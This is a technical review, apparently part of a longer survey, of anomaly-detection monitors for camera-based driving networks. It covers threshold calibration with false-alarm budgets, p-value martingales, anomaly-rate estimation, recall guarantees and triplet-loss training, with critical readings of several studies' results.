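θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

where F(e) is the probability that the error of a normal image is at most e. This gives θ ≈ 0.056 for ε = 0.05, θ ≈ 0.065 for ε = 0.01 and θ ≈ 0.076 for ε = 0.001. Each step from 0.01 downwards cuts the expected false alarms tenfold for a small change in θ, so a slight error in the curve can have a large effect on the actual rate.

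During driving, SelfOracle averages the errors of the last k images and compares the average with θ. This prevents a single odd frame from setting off an alarm.

### Testing SelfOracle in a driving simulator

Stocco and colleagues tested the monitor with three driving networks, DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur, in the Udacity simulator. They trained the networks on 124,638 images from laps that a person drove on three tracks. Each network then drove two laps of every track in eight conditions, which makes 72 simulations. One condition matched the training data. The others added a day and night cycle, rain, snow or fog, or combined the day and night cycle with one type of weather. The intensity of these added conditions changed gradually during the drive.

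The test measured whether the monitor could predict that the car would crash or leave the road. The team divided the recordings into windows of 30 images, or about three seconds. An alarm counted as a true positive only if it came in the window that ended at least four seconds before the failure. An alarm in any other window was a false positive, even if the image really was anomalous, such as when the car drove safely through thick fog. TPR is therefore calculated here from failures, and FPR from safe driving. Only the laps in normal conditions test the false-alarm budget.

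With ε = 0.05, the results for all three driving networks together were:

| Detector | AUROC | TPR | FPR, changed conditions | FPR, normal conditions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.924 | 77.0% | 11.9% | 4.6% | 28.3% |
| Simple autoencoder | 0.907 | 72.4% | 10.6% | 5.2% | 29.8% |
| Deep autoencoder | 0.911 | 55.9% | 6.1% | 4.5% | 30.2% |
| LSTM | 0.915 | 9.8% | 0.7% | 0% | 31.5% |
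| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.864 | 3.6% | 0.5% | 2.2% | 19.4% |
| DeepRoad | 0.799 | 32.7% | 9.7% | 5.4% | 12.1% |

The VAE predicted 405 of 526 failures but also raised 1,027 false alarms in the changed conditions, about five for every two correct alarms. In normal conditions, it raised false alarms in 4.6% of three-second windows, or about 55 an hour. Lowering the budget ε to 0.01 reduced this to two or three an hour (0.2% of windows), but the TPR fell to 55.9%. Stocco and colleagues had suggested budgets of 0.001 or 0.0001 when they described the method, but in the test they found that with ε below 0.01 both TPR and FPR came close to zero, which made the monitor useless.

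A good ranking does not ensure a good threshold. The LSTM, which predicts each image from the ones before it, had an AUROC almost as high as the VAE's but caught only 9.8% of failures. It raised no false alarms in normal conditions, although its budget allowed 5%, so its threshold was clearly too high. A lower threshold would have caught more failures.

DeepRoad, the rival method, passes each image through VGG19, a network trained to classify ordinary photographs. It reduces the resulting features to three numbers and measures how far they lie from those of normal images. DeepRoad's code had not been released, so Stocco and colleagues wrote their own version and gave it 3,000 training images instead of the original 600. This version predicted fewer than half as many failures as the VAE at a similar FPR. It also took about 45 milliseconds per image, compared with about 3 for the autoencoders.

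The introduction to the 2019 SelfOracle preprint by Stocco and colleagues pairs the TPR of 77% with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions, but in the results the 77% goes with a false-alarm rate of 4.6%. The introduction to the version published in 2020 omits the 1%.

The FPR also understates how often the score was above the threshold. After a false alarm, the evaluation ignored further false alarms that followed directly, because the car would already be recovering. This greatly reduced the number of windows counted. The convolutional autoencoder raised no alarms at ε = 0.01, and its results cover 16,242 safe windows in changed conditions, while the VAE's results at ε = 0.05 cover only 8,649. If all the missing windows were repeated alarms, the VAE's score was above the threshold in about 53% of safe windows, not 11.9%.

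### Did the gamma curve keep to its budget?

Stocco and colleagues regard the false-alarm rates in normal conditions as evidence that the gamma curve fits. At ε = 0.05, four of the six detectors came close to 5%, but the LSTM and the convolutional autoencoder did not. At ε = 0.01, the VAE's rate was only a fifth of the budget. Also, ε applies to single images, while the measured rates apply to three-second windows with repeated alarms left out, so a rate of 4.6% could be close to 5% partly by coincidence.

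The calibration had two weaknesses that may have partly offset each other. First, the team fitted the curve to the autoencoder's errors on its own training images. Training makes those errors smaller, so new normal images should score higher and exceed the threshold more often than planned. The effect may have been small in this test, since the normal laps used the same tracks and weather as the training laps, but it could be much larger on a new road.

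Smoothing has the opposite effect. The threshold comes from the errors of single images, but the monitor compares it with an average of several errors, which varies less. Suppose the monitor averages ten errors drawn independently from the example curve. The average then has a gamma distribution with shape 150 and rate 3,920. Its mean is still 0.038, but only 5% of averages exceed 0.044. The original threshold of 0.056 would produce almost no false alarms, but the monitor would miss anomalies that a threshold of 0.044 would catch. In practice, consecutive images resemble one another, so smoothing narrows the distribution less than this.

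A developer can avoid both problems by recording separate normal drives, running the complete monitor (including the smoothing) on them, and setting the threshold from the smoothed scores. The developer should then define the budget by what the driver experiences, such as alarms per hour.

### Combining p-values from several images

Normal images produce p-values below 0.01 about 1% of the time, so a single small p-value is weak evidence of an anomaly, but a run of them is much stronger evidence. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, the study of simulated rain in CARLA, combines p-values using a *martingale*, a quantity that, like a gambler's money in a fair game, is expected to stay the same on average.

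The gambler starts with 1, and each p-value multiplies the money by a × p^(a−1), where a is a number between 0 and 1. If p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be for normal images, this factor averages exactly 1 and the money has no tendency to grow. Take a = 0.5. A p-value of 0.5 multiplies the money by 0.71, and a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5. Ten p-values of 0.5 reduce it to 0.03, while ten of 0.01 increase it to almost ten million. To avoid having to choose a, the detector averages the result over all possible values:

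M = ∫₀¹ Π (a × pᵢ^(a−1)) da

If the p-values were independent and evenly spread, the false-alarm budget would also determine the threshold for M. M would behave like a gambler's money in a fair game, and the chance of it ever reaching 1/ε would be at most ε. Raising an alarm at M = 100 would therefore give at most a 1% chance of any false alarm during a drive of any length. The CARLA detectors do not produce such p-values, so this bound is not guaranteed for them.

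*Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022) extends the CARLA study and describes two such detectors. One uses Deep SVDD to calculate a p-value for each image and combines the p-values of the last N images. The other uses a VAE to rebuild the same image N times from slightly different codes, which gives N p-values for one image. The 2020 paper treated these N values as independent and uniformly distributed. The 2022 version corrects this, because the values all depend on the same image and do not come from the distribution that produced the calibration set. M is still a useful summary for the VAE detector, but its size no longer has a known relation to the false-alarm rate.

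The VAE detector also adds up evidence over time with a procedure called CUSUM:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log Mₜ − δ)

The constant δ stops S from creeping upwards in normal conditions, and the detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit τ.

### Emergency braking and painted lines

In the main test, a simulated car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h approached a stationary car about 100 metres ahead. One network estimated the distance from camera images, and a second controlled the brakes. The distance network and the detectors were trained on 8,160 images with a rain setting between 0 and 20 on CARLA's scale of 0 to 100. Another 2,040 images formed the calibration set. The rain affected only the picture, not tyre grip. In one run with heavier rain, the distance error grew to almost 11 metres, compared with an average of 0.56 metres in testing, and the car hit the obstacle.

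The team ran 200 simulations, 108 in which the rain stayed within the training range and 92 in which it increased beyond it. Depending on the settings, the detectors raised false alarms in at most two of the 108 normal runs and missed at most two of the other 92. The average delay after the rain passed 20 was 12 to 24 images, or 0.6 to 1.2 seconds at 20 images a second. A car at 95 km/h covers about 26 metres in a second, so this delay uses up much of the distance available for braking. However, the distance estimate was still fairly accurate when the rain had just passed 20.

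Cai and Koutsoukos searched for values of δ and τ that kept the average delay below 25 images and produced fewer than two false alarms. Measuring the delay requires rainy runs, so anomalous images influenced the threshold, and these results do not show that a false-alarm budget determined the false-alarm rate. They note that a developer could set the threshold from normal data alone, but some anomalous data improves it. They describe no separate simulations for this search, so the reported rates are probably somewhat optimistic. The test is also too small to establish a very low false-alarm rate, since zero false alarms in 108 independent runs is compatible with a true rate of almost 3% of runs.

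Cai and Koutsoukos also tested the detectors outside a simulator, on camera recordings from a Ford research car, with a network that estimated changes in the car's heading. The training and calibration images came from a drive on motorways and bridges in cloudy weather, and the anomalies from a sunny drive through residential streets. Without the saliency maps described below, the detectors raised no false alarms in 50 normal clips of 20 seconds and missed at most one of 50 anomalous clips. The average delay was 10 to 14 images, or about 1.5 to 2 seconds at seven images a second. The two sets were easy to tell apart because both the weather and the type of road had changed.

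A third test attacked a simulated car's steering by painting two black lines on the road to mislead the driving network. The car crashed in 69 of 105 runs, and the detectors flagged all 105. The lines were just as unusual in the 36 runs without a crash. According to the 2020 paper, an out-of-distribution image does not necessarily lead to a large error. The perfect score is hard to interpret because neither version of the study gives a false-alarm rate for a set of runs without painted lines. The calibration set also had only 127 images, too few for a budget much below 1%.

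To reduce alarms about irrelevant details, the 2022 version adds *saliency maps*, which estimate how much each part of the image affects the driving network's output. The VAE detector then gives more weight to reconstruction errors in the parts that matter more to that output. This helped with a speed-limit sign that the VAE reconstructed badly but that had little to do with the distance ahead. In the braking test, adding saliency maps also slowed detection, for example from 18.7 images to 23.4 with the same settings.

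### Finding out which condition changed

*Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues, 2021) applies the same procedure to a score from the latent space. A β-VAE is a VAE with a stronger penalty on codes that stray from a standard normal distribution. The penalty is meant to make individual numbers in the code respond to separate features of the scene, such as rain or brightness. Here β is a weight in the training loss, not the rate of the gamma curve.

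The detector looks at the five most informative of the code's 30 numbers. For each of them, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The score is the average *KL divergence*, a measure of how far these distributions lie from the standard normal one:

KL = ½ × (μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1)

The experiment used 4,000 CARLA images for training and 2,000 for calibration, and combined the p-values of the last 20 images. It also tracked the number most sensitive to rain and the one most sensitive to brightness. In test scenes where only the rain increased, the detector and the rain signal crossed their limits but the brightness signal did not. When only the brightness increased, the brightness signal crossed its limit and the rain signal did not. After an alarm, the car switched from the driving network to CARLA's built-in autopilot.

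Knowing that rain caused the alarm could help a car choose a suitable response, such as relying more on radar. But the evidence is limited because the detailed test used five scenes of 260 images each and a car moving at 0.5 metres a second. Ramakrishna and colleagues tuned the alarm limits on trial runs to balance false alarms against delay, so ε did not set the threshold here either. Their paper also swaps the formulas for precision and recall, so readers should exchange those two figures, but F1 is unaffected.

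### Similar frames and missed anomalies

Images from a drive are not exchangeable, because each one closely resembles the one before it. One unfamiliar but harmless bridge can therefore produce dozens of high scores in a row. Ramakrishna and colleagues state that a fixed threshold on single p-values is not valid for such data. Like Cai and Koutsoukos, they instead assume that images within a short window are close enough to exchangeable.

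The braking results give a reason to doubt this. With 20 images per window, one setting of the Deep SVDD detector raised an alarm when log M exceeded 16, or M exceeded about 9 million. With independent, evenly spread p-values, the chance of a false alarm in any one window is at most one in 9 million. The 108 normal runs, at about 140 images each, contain roughly 15,000 windows, so the chance of any false alarm among them would be below 0.2%, yet one occurred. A single false alarm proves little, but the similarity of consecutive images is a likely explanation for it.

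Cai and Koutsoukos chose the window length by measuring how the correlation between images' scores varied with the time between the images. In the braking test, the average correlation fell below 0.1 for images more than nine frames apart, so they used windows of ten or more. But most pairs in a window of ten consecutive images are closer together than that. Using every tenth image would reduce the correlation, but collecting ten images would then take about 4.5 seconds.

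The similarity between consecutive images also makes a calibration set less informative than its size suggests. At ten images a second, 2,000 consecutive images cover just over three minutes of driving and may show only a few different places. For the steering and Ford tests, the team shuffled the images before splitting them into training and calibration sets. Many calibration images therefore had near-copies in the training set, so the calibration scores were probably too low. Splitting the data by whole drives would avoid this and show how much the false-alarm rate varies between roads.

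Even a threshold that meets the false-alarm budget exactly does not limit the number of missed anomalies. A monitor that ignored the camera and flagged 5% of images at random would meet a 5% budget but catch only 5% of anomalies. The budget does not determine precision either, because precision also depends on how common anomalies are.

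## Using a known anomaly rate to set and check the threshold

The anomaly rate π is the share of anomalous images among all those the monitor receives. It depends on the roads, weather and traffic, and no monitor setting changes it. The developer chooses the false-alarm budget ε and can enforce it with normal images alone. The two are easy to confuse because both are usually small percentages and a developer can use either as the share of images to flag. With ε = 5% and π = 1%, the monitor is allowed to wrongly flag up to one in 20 normal images, while one in 100 of all images is anomalous.

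### Where an anomaly rate could come from

Existing records cover only some kinds of anomaly. Weather statistics show how often a route has fog or heavy rain, but not how often cargo falls off lorries. Disengagement records, which list when a test driver took over from the driving system, leave out anomalous scenes that the system handled well and include takeovers unrelated to unusual images. Fleet logs cover far more driving, but somebody has to decide which logged events count as anomalies.

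An audit measures π more directly by having people inspect a random sample of operating images and count the anomalous ones. If they find 20 among 1,000 independent images, the estimate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2% to 3.1%. Neighbouring frames from the same drive carry less information, so the sample should come from many drives.

*DQS* (2025) uses fewer human labels. A person labels a few selected stretches of data, and the method uses those labels to adjust the threshold. Because the stretches are not a random sample, their labels would not give π directly.

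### From the anomaly rate to precision

The alarm rate a is the share of all images that the monitor flags. A share π of the images is anomalous, and the monitor flags a fraction TPR of those. The remaining share, 1 − π, is normal, and the monitor flags a fraction FPR of those. Therefore

a = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

and precision is π × TPR / a.

Take 10,000 images with π = 1%, a TPR of 77% and an FPR of 5%. The monitor flags 77 of the 100 anomalous images and 495 of the 9,900 normal ones, so only 13% of its 572 alarms are correct. The same monitor would perform very differently where anomalies were rarer or more common:

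| Anomaly rate π | True alarms | False alarms | Alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 5.1% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 77 | 495 | 5.7% | 13% |
| 10% | 770 | 450 | 12.2% | 63% |

With π = 1%, a precision of 50% would require an FPR of about 0.8% with no loss of true alarms. The table also shows that the alarm rate is a weak indicator of how common rare anomalies are. It rises by only about 0.6 percentage points when the anomaly rate increases tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%.

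### Flagging the top π of scores

A developer who knows the anomaly rate π can sort a batch of unlabelled operating images by anomaly score and flag the top fraction π. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) suggests this rule when the rate is roughly known. If every anomalous image scores higher than every normal one, the rule finds all the anomalies and raises no false alarms.

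Precision equals recall even when the ranking is imperfect, because the rule flags πN of the N images, which is also the number of anomalous images. Both metrics therefore divide the number of correct alarms by the same number. For example, if 100 of 10,000 images are anomalous and 60 of the 100 flagged images are among them, precision and recall are both 60%, with 40 false alarms and 40 misses.

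The rule therefore always produces as many false alarms as misses. A developer who would accept ten false alarms to avoid one miss needs a lower threshold, so knowing π is not enough to choose the best threshold.

The rule also requires data that contains anomalies at the rate π. If the developer applies it to 10,000 held-out normal images, the top 1% consists of 100 normal images. The resulting threshold has an FPR of 1%, the same as if the developer had chosen ε = 1%. On a road where π is also 1%, the monitor would flag about 99 normal images in every 10,000, plus none, some or all of the 100 anomalous ones.

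### The "contamination" setting in software

Many anomaly detection programs take this share as a parameter called "contamination". One is the *isolation forest*, which repeatedly splits the data at random and gives high anomaly scores to points that become separated after few splits. *Anomaly Detection in Soil Heavy Metal Contamination Using Unsupervised Learning* (2026) used the version in the Python library scikit-learn and set contamination to 0.15, on the assumption that a modest proportion of the data were outliers. This setting makes the program flag about 15% of the data it was fitted to, however many points are actually anomalous.

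Some papers openly treat the anomaly-rate setting as a choice. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026) defines it as the fraction of the dataset to mark as anomalous. On past security events, flagging 2.5% caught 40% of the malicious ones, and flagging 20% caught all of them. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) reports results over a range of settings because it could not justify a single value.

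*Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) instead sets its threshold from the number of alerts a team can review in a day. This fixes the alarm rate a, which is different from both π and ε. The same approach could work for a fleet with remote operators, but if they can check only 50 of every 10,000 images and 100 of those 10,000 are anomalous, recall cannot exceed 50%.

"Contamination" can also mean the share of anomalies hidden in the *training* data. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) uses the word this way and notes that studies usually consider values from 0% to 20%. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues, 2026) notes that this share is rarely known in practice and proposes a way to remove the anomalies without knowing it. A carefully checked training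 set might contain 0.1% anomalies while the car meets 3% on the road, so neither figure can substitute for the other.

The one-class SVM's parameter ν, which limits the share of training points outside the boundary, is similarly ambiguous. If the training images are clean, ν roughly limits the false-alarm rate, but if they are unchecked, setting ν to the suspected share of anomalies is close to applying the top-π rule.

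### Estimating recall without labelled anomalies

A known π also makes it possible to check a threshold after choosing it. The developer counts alarms in operation to get a, measures the FPR on held-out normal images and rearranges the formula for the alarm rate:

TPR = (a − (1 − π) × FPR) / π

With a = 2.5%, FPR = 1% and π = 2%, the estimated recall is 76%. But the result changes sharply with π:

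| Assumed π | Estimated recall |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | 101% |
| 2% | 76% |
| 3% | 51% |
| 5% | 31% |

Writing the formula as TPR = FPR + (a − FPR) / π makes the reason clearer. The monitor's alarm rate is 1.5 percentage points higher than it would be if every image were normal. If we assume fewer anomalies, the monitor must have caught a larger share of them to produce this difference.

The impossible 101% means that π must be slightly above 1.5%, provided that a and FPR are correct. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, prove the general lower limit:

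π ≥ (a − FPR) / (1 − FPR)

They also prove that no useful upper limit holds for every distribution of continuous data. Some anomalies may resemble normal images so closely that we cannot tell from unlabelled data how many there are. We therefore cannot use the scores alone to rule out a π of 5% and a recall of only 31%.

An error in the FPR can distort the recall estimate similarly. Suppose new roads have raised the true FPR from 1% to 1.5%, but the developer still uses the old figure. The formula then counts the extra false alarms as detected anomalies and gives a recall of 76%, when the true value is about 52%. Even if π is known exactly and the FPR has not changed, measuring a and FPR on 10,000 independent images each gives a 95% interval for recall of roughly 58% to 94%.

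If π comes from an audit, it is simpler to estimate recall directly from the anomalous images the audit found, which requires neither π nor the FPR. For example, if the monitor flags 15 of 20 such images, the estimated recall is 75%, with an interval from about 51% to 91%. The formula is more useful when π comes from a source without labelled images, such as weather records.

### Setting the threshold for a chosen recall

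Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, use the same arithmetic to choose a threshold. Let F(x) be the share of images with a score of at most x. The share for anomalous images is then

F_anomalous(x) = (F_operating(x) − (1 − π) × F_normal(x)) / π

Both terms on the right can be estimated without labelled anomalies. For a target recall of 95%, the threshold is the highest value at which F_anomalous is at most q = 5%.

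With limited data, the threshold may miss the target. Liu and colleagues prove that recall will be at least 1 − q − t, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the normal and operating sets each contain n independent examples and

n > ½ × ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/t)² × ((2 − π)/π)²

Here t is the accepted shortfall in recall and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With q, t and δ all at 5%, the guaranteed recall is 90%. This guarantee requires about 315,000 images in each set when π = 10%, and about 35 million when π = 1%. Recording 35 million images at ten per second takes about 960 hours, and consecutive frames are not independent.

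In practice, fewer examples may be enough. Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with nine measurements per example, three or four of which were shifted in the anomalies. They aimed for 98% recall, repeated each test 100 times and obtained these averages:

| Anomaly rate | 100 examples per set | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71.0% | 88.4% | 93.2% |
| 5% | 82.6% | 94.0% | 96.5% |
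| 10% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 97.5% |
| 20% | 94.6% | 97.2% | 97.7% |

The number of anomalies in the operating set explains most of this pattern. At a rate of 1%, a set of 100 examples contains only about one anomaly.

The guarantee does not limit false alarms. If the anomaly scores barely separate normal from anomalous data, the method has to flag much of the normal data to reach its target. In the extended version, *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2022), the false positive rate ranged from 0.06% to 85% across six standard datasets.

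Overstating π, for example by using a cautious upper estimate, lowers the threshold, which protects recall but can add many false alarms. The 2022 version tested this by overstating true rates of 10%, 20% and 40% by 0.2 to 1 percentage point. Recall rose by at most 4.7 points, while the FPR rose by as much as 24.6 points.

### When the anomaly rate changes with season or route

Suppose the anomaly rate π is 1% in summer and 5% in winter, and only the proportion of anomalous images changes. A fixed threshold keeps the same TPR and FPR, although its precision improves in winter. The top-π rule fails if the developer does not update π. Flagging the top 1% in winter catches at most a fifth of the anomalies, and if the top 5% are flagged in summer, at least 80% of the alarms are false.

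An outdated π also distorts the recall estimate. A monitor with a recall of 76% and an FPR of 1% flags 1.75% of summer images. A developer who still assumed the winter rate of 5% would calculate a recall of 16% and might replace a monitor that works well.

If both rates are known, the difference between the seasons can be useful. The same monitor flags 4.75% of winter images, so

TPR − FPR = (4.75% − 1.75%) / (5% − 1%) = 75%

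Substituting this into the summer alarm rate gives an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 76%, without any images certified as normal. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (2026) studies this kind of problem, where two unlabelled datasets contain the same two classes in different proportions. It shows that knowing the proportions is enough to recover the distribution of each class.

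Seasons change more than the proportions, since winter snow and low sun also make ordinary streets look different. Liu and colleagues note that their threshold still works when π changes, but only if new anomalies come from the same distribution as the old ones. Recall measured in July may therefore not apply in January.

Some methods instead limit the share of alarms that are false, which makes the threshold stricter when anomalies are rare. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) tests one such method. The best version detected 80% of anomalies when they made up 20% of the data, but only 22% when they made up 10%.

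### Weighing false alarms against misses

A developer who can put a cost on each kind of mistake can calculate when an alarm is worthwhile. Let C_false be the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a missed anomaly. The expected cost of an alarm is C_false times the probability that the image is normal, and the expected cost of no alarm is C_miss times the probability that it is anomalous. By Bayes' rule, the monitor should raise an alarm when

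p_anomalous(x) / p_normal(x) > ((1 − π) / π) × (C_false / C_miss)

The left side, the *likelihood ratio*, compares how common images like x are among anomalous and normal images. If π = 1% and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the right side is 99 × 0.01 = 0.99. The monitor should then flag any image that is at least about as common among anomalies as among normal images. If π were 0.1%, the ratio would have to exceed about 10. This version of the rule treats every miss as equally bad, although missing a person on the road is far worse than missing an unusual but harmless bridge.

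Normal training images contain no information about p_anomalous. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* explains that the usual substitute is to assume that anomalies are uniformly distributed, which leaves only the density of normal images to estimate. Blanchard and colleagues warn that detectors built on this assumption can perform arbitrarily badly when real anomalies are far from uniform and overlap with normal data.

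They show that unlabelled operating images can supply the missing information:

p_operating(x) / p_normal(x) = (1 − π) + π × p_anomalous(x) / p_normal(x)

A classifier trained to tell operating images from normal ones can estimate the left side. The left side rises with the likelihood ratio, so both rank images in the same order. A developer with a fixed limit on false alarms can use this ranking without knowing π, as long as π is above zero, but the cost-based rule still requires π.

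This approach is very demanding when anomalies are rare. In the example with π = 1% and a cost ratio of 100, the ratio on the left side is 0.99 for images that never occur among anomalies, and the monitor should raise an alarm when it exceeds 0.9999. The classifier would therefore have to estimate this ratio with an error of less than 1%. It would also respond to any harmless difference between the two sets of images, such as a new camera.

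*Risk-Based Thresholding for Reliable Anomaly Detection in Concentrated Solar Power Plants* (2025) also notes that the best threshold depends on the anomaly rate, which is unknown in practice. Its method lets the detector abstain on unclear cases. In a car, abstaining would still require a decision about what to do next.

### Estimating the anomaly rate from unlabelled data

In *Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Perini, Bürkner and Klami (2022) estimate a probability distribution for π instead of a single value. Their method scores every example with ten anomaly detectors and groups examples with similar scores. It assumes each group is either entirely normal or entirely anomalous, and orders the groups from most to least unusual. It then estimates how likely it is that only the first group is anomalous, or the first two, and so on. Adding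 up the sizes of the anomalous groups in each case gives the distribution for π.

The user has to set the probability that the data contains no anomalies and the probability that more than 15% of it is anomalous. Both default to 1%. The method also rules out values of π above 25%.

Perini and colleagues tested it on 20 standard datasets and on sensor data from two wind turbines with ice on their blades. The mean of the estimated distribution differed from the true rate by an average of 2.6 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for the best of 21 alternatives. The distributions were also well calibrated, meaning their intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should. For the detectors that did best on each dataset, using the estimated rate instead of the true rate to set the threshold lowered F1 by about 12%.

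An average error of 2.6 points may be acceptable when 10% of the data is anomalous, but it would be larger than π on a road where π is 1% or 2%. The error might be smaller on such data, but the average does not show whether it is.

Using such an estimate to check recall is also partly circular. The method can count only anomalies whose scores differ from those of normal data. If images of lost cargo score like ordinary road images, it counts them as normal and underestimates π. In the earlier example, with a = 2.5% and FPR = 1%, suppose the true π is 3% but the method estimates 1.6%. The calculated recall is then 95% instead of 51%, because the estimate of π leaves out the anomalies that the monitor misses.

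Liu and colleagues (2022) compared nine estimators that use both a clean normal set and unlabelled data. With small samples and few anomalies, some greatly overestimated the anomaly rate π, while two others tended to underestimate it. They recommend calculating three estimates and checking whether they agree. They tested only rates of 10%, 20% and 40%, so their results give little guidance for a rate near 1%.

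*Unsupervised anomaly detection in MeV ultrafast electron diffraction* (2025) used image data with a lower anomaly rate. Without using labels, it fitted one curve to the errors of normal images and another to those of faulty images. When 2% of the images were faulty, the fit estimated 3%, and the automatic threshold kept the FPR to 0.22%. The paper describes the two shares as agreeing, but the difference matters for checking recall. In the earlier example, raising the assumed anomaly rate from 2% to 3% lowered the recall estimate from 76% to 51%.

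The choice of curves also depends on the detector. *K^4* (2025) explains that density-based scores often roughly follow an exponential or gamma distribution, while scores from one-class classifiers tend to have a sharp edge near zero and a long tail. A developer who replaces the detector may therefore need different curves.

### A test on driving data, but not on images

Nobody appears to have tested these uses of π on driving images. The closest study, *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios* (Le, Manhardt and colleagues, 2025), used 100 hours of recordings from public roads in Europe. Its detector used summaries of six-second periods, including changes in speed, weather, lane keeping and collision risk, rather than the camera images.

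Le and colleagues set the contamination level by hand and did not test how much the results depended on it. They had no labelled anomalies, so they wrote rules to identify likely ones, such as sudden changes of speed on a wet road. These rules marked 550 periods, about 2% of the dataset. The rules used the same features as the detector, which probably increased agreement between the two.

The detector was a deep isolation forest. Of the 100 periods it scored highest, 84 were among the 550 likely anomalies, compared with 65 for an ordinary isolation forest. The paper describes this as detecting 84% of the likely anomalies, but 84% is the precision. The recall was 84 out of 550, or 15%. Precision and recall would have been equal if the team had flagged the top 550 periods.

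The comparison with random selection is also puzzling, because 100 randomly selected periods contained 12 of the likely anomalies, when a 2% anomaly rate would predict about two.

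## Triplet losses: learning which images should lie close together

If normal and anomalous images get overlapping scores, moving the threshold only trades misses for false alarms. One way to reduce the overlap is to train the encoder to give similar images nearby codes and dissimilar images distant ones. A monitor can then score a new image by how far its code lies from the codes of normal images.

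A *triplet loss* trains an encoder to place an image, the anchor, closer to a similar example than to a dissimilar one, the *triplet negative*. For a one-class monitor, the obvious triplet negative would be an anomalous image, but the developer has none. Most methods therefore use another normal image, such as one of a roundabout when the anchor shows a crossing. The encoder then learns how normal images differ from one another, which helps only if anomalous images differ from normal ones in the same respects.

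The problem disappears when labelled anomalies are available. *TripletAD* (Wadhwa and Nath, 2026) puts at least one anomaly into every triplet. On a set of speech recordings with 43 labelled anomalies for training, its detector reached an AUPR of 0.394, compared with 0.275 for the best of six alternatives. With only ten labelled anomalies, its AUPR fell to 0.093, and three of the alternatives did better.

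### How the loss works

For an anchor a, a similar example p and a triplet negative n, the loss is

loss = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

where d is the distance between two codes and m is the *margin*. The loss is zero once the triplet negative is further from the anchor than the similar example is, by at least the margin.

Suppose the similar example is at distance 0.6, the triplet negative is at 0.9 and the margin is 0.5. The loss is 0.6 − 0.9 + 0.5 = 0.2. Training can reduce it by moving the similar example closer, the triplet negative further away, or both. If the triplet negative moves to 1.2, the sum is −0.1, so the loss is zero and this triplet no longer changes the encoder.

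The triplet loss depends only on the difference between the two distances. Distances of 10.6 and 11.2 would also give a loss of zero, so a low loss does not guarantee that similar images form a compact cluster. The loss does discourage the collapse that can occur in Deep SVDD, in which every image gets the same code, because both distances would then be zero and every triplet would have a loss of 0.5, the full margin.

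*FaceNet* (2015), a face-recognition system, used this loss with two photographs of one person and a photograph of someone else. It used squared distances, while some later studies use unsquared distances, so the margins are not directly comparable.

An autoencoder can combine the triplet loss with its reconstruction loss:

total loss = λ₁ × triplet loss + λ₂ × reconstruction loss

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the triplet loss, which arranges the codes by similarity, and the reconstruction loss, which makes the codes keep details that the triplets do not require, such as the exact curve of a road.

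### Choosing useful triplets

A set of 1,000 images in ten equal classes contains about 89 million possible triplets, and most soon have a loss of zero. *Triplet mining* is the search for useful ones. With a margin of 0.5 and the similar example at 0.6, triplet negatives fall into three groups:

| Triplet negative | Example distance | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: beyond the margin | 1.2 | 0 |
| Semi-hard: further than the similar example, but within the margin | 0.9 | 0.2 |
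| Hard: closer than the similar example | 0.4 | 0.7 |

*In Defense of the Triplet Loss for Person Re-Identification* (2017) explains the problem with easy triplets with pictures of pedestrians. A network learns nothing from repeated comparisons of different people in differently coloured clothes. It learns much more from images of two people who look alike, or of one person in very different poses. The paper's "batch hard" method draws several people at random and several images of each. For every image in this batch, it picks the most distant image of the same person and the closest image of anyone else.

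Searching the whole training set for the hardest examples would take too much computation, and it could also make training worse. In *FaceNet*'s case, mislabelled and badly photographed faces would dominate the selection. *FaceNet* therefore searched within small batches and used semi-hard negatives. Unchecked road footage carries a similar risk, since an unnoticed anomalous frame could be selected repeatedly as a "hard" example.

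A developer can choose a mining method without anomalous images. In *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) chose theirs by how accurately the network classified normal validation images. Random mining gave higher accuracy with ten classes, and semi-hard mining did with 100 or 200. Classification accuracy does not show which method detects anomalies better.

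### Where the triplet negatives come from

Each substitute for an anomalous image brings outside knowledge into training. If the triplet negative comes from another normal class, that knowledge is the class labels. An encoder trained to separate cars, lorries and bicycles learns the features that distinguish them, and those features may or may not help it detect a sofa on the road.

Scenes with different road layouts don't need manual labels if a map shows how the lanes connect. The encoder learns to tell a crossing from a roundabout, but the map has no information about weather or obstacles.

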